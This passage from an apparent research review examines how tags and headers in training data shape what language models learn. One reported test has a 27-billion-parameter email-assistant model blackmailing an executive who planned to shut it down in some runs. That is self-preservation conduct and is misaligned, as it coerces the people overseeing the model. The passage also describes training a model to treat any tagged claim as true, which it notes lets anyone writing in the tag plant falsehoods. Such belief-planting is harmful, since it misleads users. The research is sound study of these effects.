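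*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) challenges the idea that junk text does lasting harm. In its experiments, adding random text or documents with shuffled words to a pool of 670 million tokens of web text made smaller models perform worse than they did on the clean pool, but the gap closed as models grew. With enough training, the shuffled documents helped large models, because they came from pages outside the pool and kept those pages' word frequencies.

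This doesn't directly contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, because random or shuffled text is easy to recognise without a label. Their useful and junk biographies had the same format, so a model could tell them apart only by learning the names. A tag should help most when, as in their biographies, the text itself has few clues to its quality.

### A tag whose contents become facts

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to treat any claim in a tag as true. Each training example began with a tag stating a claim, for instance that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared, followed by a document written as if the claim were true. They computed the loss only on the document. Training rewarded the model for treating the claim as true because doing so helped it predict the document.

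Qwen3-8B's belief rate on simple questions about new false claims in the tag rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000, with 100 documents for each claim. This rate excludes answers that cite the tag or prompt.

The variety of claims seems to matter more than the number of documents about each one. In a separate test with just 40 training claims, increasing the documents per claim from one to 500 raised the belief rate from 0.21 to 0.32, and most of that gain had appeared by 100 documents per claim.

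The trained models used the claims in their reasoning. When the tag gave Apple's founding year as 1995, Qwen3-8B calculated that the company was 28 years old, assuming the year was 2023. OLMo-2-7B, trained in the same way, received the same claim with a question that cited Apple's own history, which places the company's founding in Cupertino in 1976. The model made up a 2006 rebranding to explain the discrepancy. In that answer, the tag overrode both parametric memory and contrary evidence in the prompt.

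Sutradhar and Roger also included documents with true claims in the tag. Without these documents, the tag would always have preceded a falsehood, and the model could have learned to treat it as a sign that the text was false.

They also included ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, and used the original model's answers as the training targets. When they trained on documents alone, the false beliefs leaked into answers without the tag at a rate of at least 0.56, compared with 0.10 for models finetuned on a single claim in the usual way. The ordinary requests provide examples of how to answer when the header is absent, which most of the experiments with warnings lacked.

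The trained model's beliefs were fairly fragile. When a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong, the model still asserted it at the end of 47% of conversations. The original model did so in under 1% with the same tag, while models finetuned on the specific claim did so more often than either. An extra round of training that rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning the tag raised the trained model's rate to 55%.

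The larger Qwen3.6-27B followed the tag differently. After training on 1,000 or more claims, it went along with about 90% of new ones, but its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2 because its answers usually included the claim's source. This is arguably a better result than the smaller model's for someone who wants a model to keep track of its sources.

The tag also had no clear effect on behavior in one test, where a version of the 27-billion-parameter model worked as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs when the tag labeled the mailbox as real, and in 13 of 120 runs without that label.

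### Does the model still register the falsehood?

A model that acts on a tagged claim might believe it or might only be going along with it. To investigate, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activity in a network's middle layers into the words it points toward. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false" and "mistaken" or their Chinese equivalents.

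At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for a false claim and 0.01 for a true one. The trained model averaged 0.01 for both. A model finetuned on one claim gave a similarly low reading for that claim, but 0.32 for other false claims.

The training also made the model less sensitive to falsehood outside the tag. On another set of false statements in an untagged prompt, the reading fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. So part of the drop isn't specific to the tag, although readings inside the tag were even lower, at 0.01 or less. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so a badly calibrated lens is an unlikely explanation.

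A low reading is still weak evidence of belief. Before the extra round of training, readings did not predict which claims the model would defend when a user pushed back (a correlation of 0.03). After that round, the model gave up claims with higher readings more often (a correlation of −0.37). The lens can show that the model has stopped flagging a claim as false, but the model could still abandon that claim under mild pressure.

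### Why these tags worked and warnings didn't

In these experiments, the tag helped the model predict the training text. In Krasheninnikov et al. and Berglund et al., it indicated which statements would agree with other training examples. In Allen-Zhu and Li, it marked facts that would recur, and in Sutradhar and Roger, it stated the document's assumptions. The pattern also held across many people, chatbots or claims, so learning the general rule helped more than memorising single cases.

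A model can learn much less from a warning above thousands of documents about one false story, because usually nothing else in the training data depends on whether the story is true.

If this explanation is right, a warning should work better after the model has trained on many false claims with warnings, alongside questions whose answers contradict those claims. The unreliable tag in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment is the closest thing to a test. The tag reduced learning, but the model still partly absorbed the tagged definitions, even those that its training questions contradicted.

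They also skipped the first stage of training and replaced the random strings with "is" and "is not", which already had a meaning. That meaning had some effect, since the model did better on the "is" definitions when asked for names, but not when asked less direct questions, such as where the person had lived.

### Tags that are sometimes wrong or missing

The more consistently a tag has agreed with other training data, the more readily a model follows it when it is wrong, as with the misplaced reward tags on science questions. This agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could make a source look reliable by appearing to support one another.

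Training a model to always treat a tag's contents as true also lets anyone who can write in the tag plant a falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger intend their tag as a research tool, not for deployed models. As a side effect, their training raised the average probability the model gave to invented things being real, such as a mineral called orrenite, from 0.01 to 0.12. Finetuning on a single false claim raised it to 0.34.

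A possible remedy is to train with some wrong tags. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) measured what networks learn from this in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* They trained small transformers on tasks in which a hidden rule of five numbers turned an input into an output. Half of the training prompts included a description that approximated the five numbers, and prompts could also contain worked examples. Depending on the network, the description matched the task in 100%, 99% or 90% of cases and was otherwise unrelated to it.

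With no worked examples to check the description against, the ideal prediction is:

prediction = p · (m · x)

Here p is the probability that the description is relevant, so a description that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.9. The networks trained at that level of reliability gave it a weight of about 0.88. They kept roughly the same weight in tests where every description was right, and so lost 40% of the possible benefit, measured by how many worked examples the description could replace. The descriptions alone did not show that they were more reliable in the tests than in training.

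The opposite mismatch, training on perfect descriptions and testing with 10% wrong, did little harm by this measure. But both mismatches add about the same amount of squared error. For a fairly precise description, Nguyen and colleagues' equations imply that using a weight of 1 instead of 0.9, or the reverse, adds about 0.5 to the average squared error. That doubles the error when descriptions are always right, since the ideal error is 0.5, but raises it by only about 5% when 10% of them are wrong, since the ideal error is then 9.9.

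The same equations show that a few wrong descriptions in training offer little protection if the model has no other information. When a description is wrong, the average squared error is about 100 for a network that relies on it fully, about 90 for one that gives it a weight of 0.9, and 50 for one that ignores it.

Worked examples change this, because an ideal predictor can use them to check the description. A very precise description that is right 90% of the time is worth only about five examples on its own, but alongside 100 examples it is worth about 84 additional examples. Nguyen and colleagues also tested three language models with reasoning enabled, and these relied less on a description when the examples contradicted it. This suggests that wrong headers in training would be most instructive above documents long enough to reveal the error.

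Leaving out some headers, as in a cooldown or StarCoder's training, prepares a model to work without them but doesn't show it what text follows a false header. The same is true of Sutradhar and Roger's examples with an empty tag or none. The model learned from their irrelevant facts when to leave a tag out of its answer, but the documents always agreed with their tags.

How many wrong headers the training data would need to include is an open question. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, an error rate of 5% wasn't enough to make the evidence outweigh the tag, and even at 25%, Berglund and colleagues' model favored the better outlet 92% of the time. Both experiments spread the contrary evidence across separate training examples, whereas a web page under the wrong address contains much of the evidence itself. A direct test would pretrain several models with different shares of their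 web addresses swapped, then measure how much conflicting text it takes before each one stops following the header.
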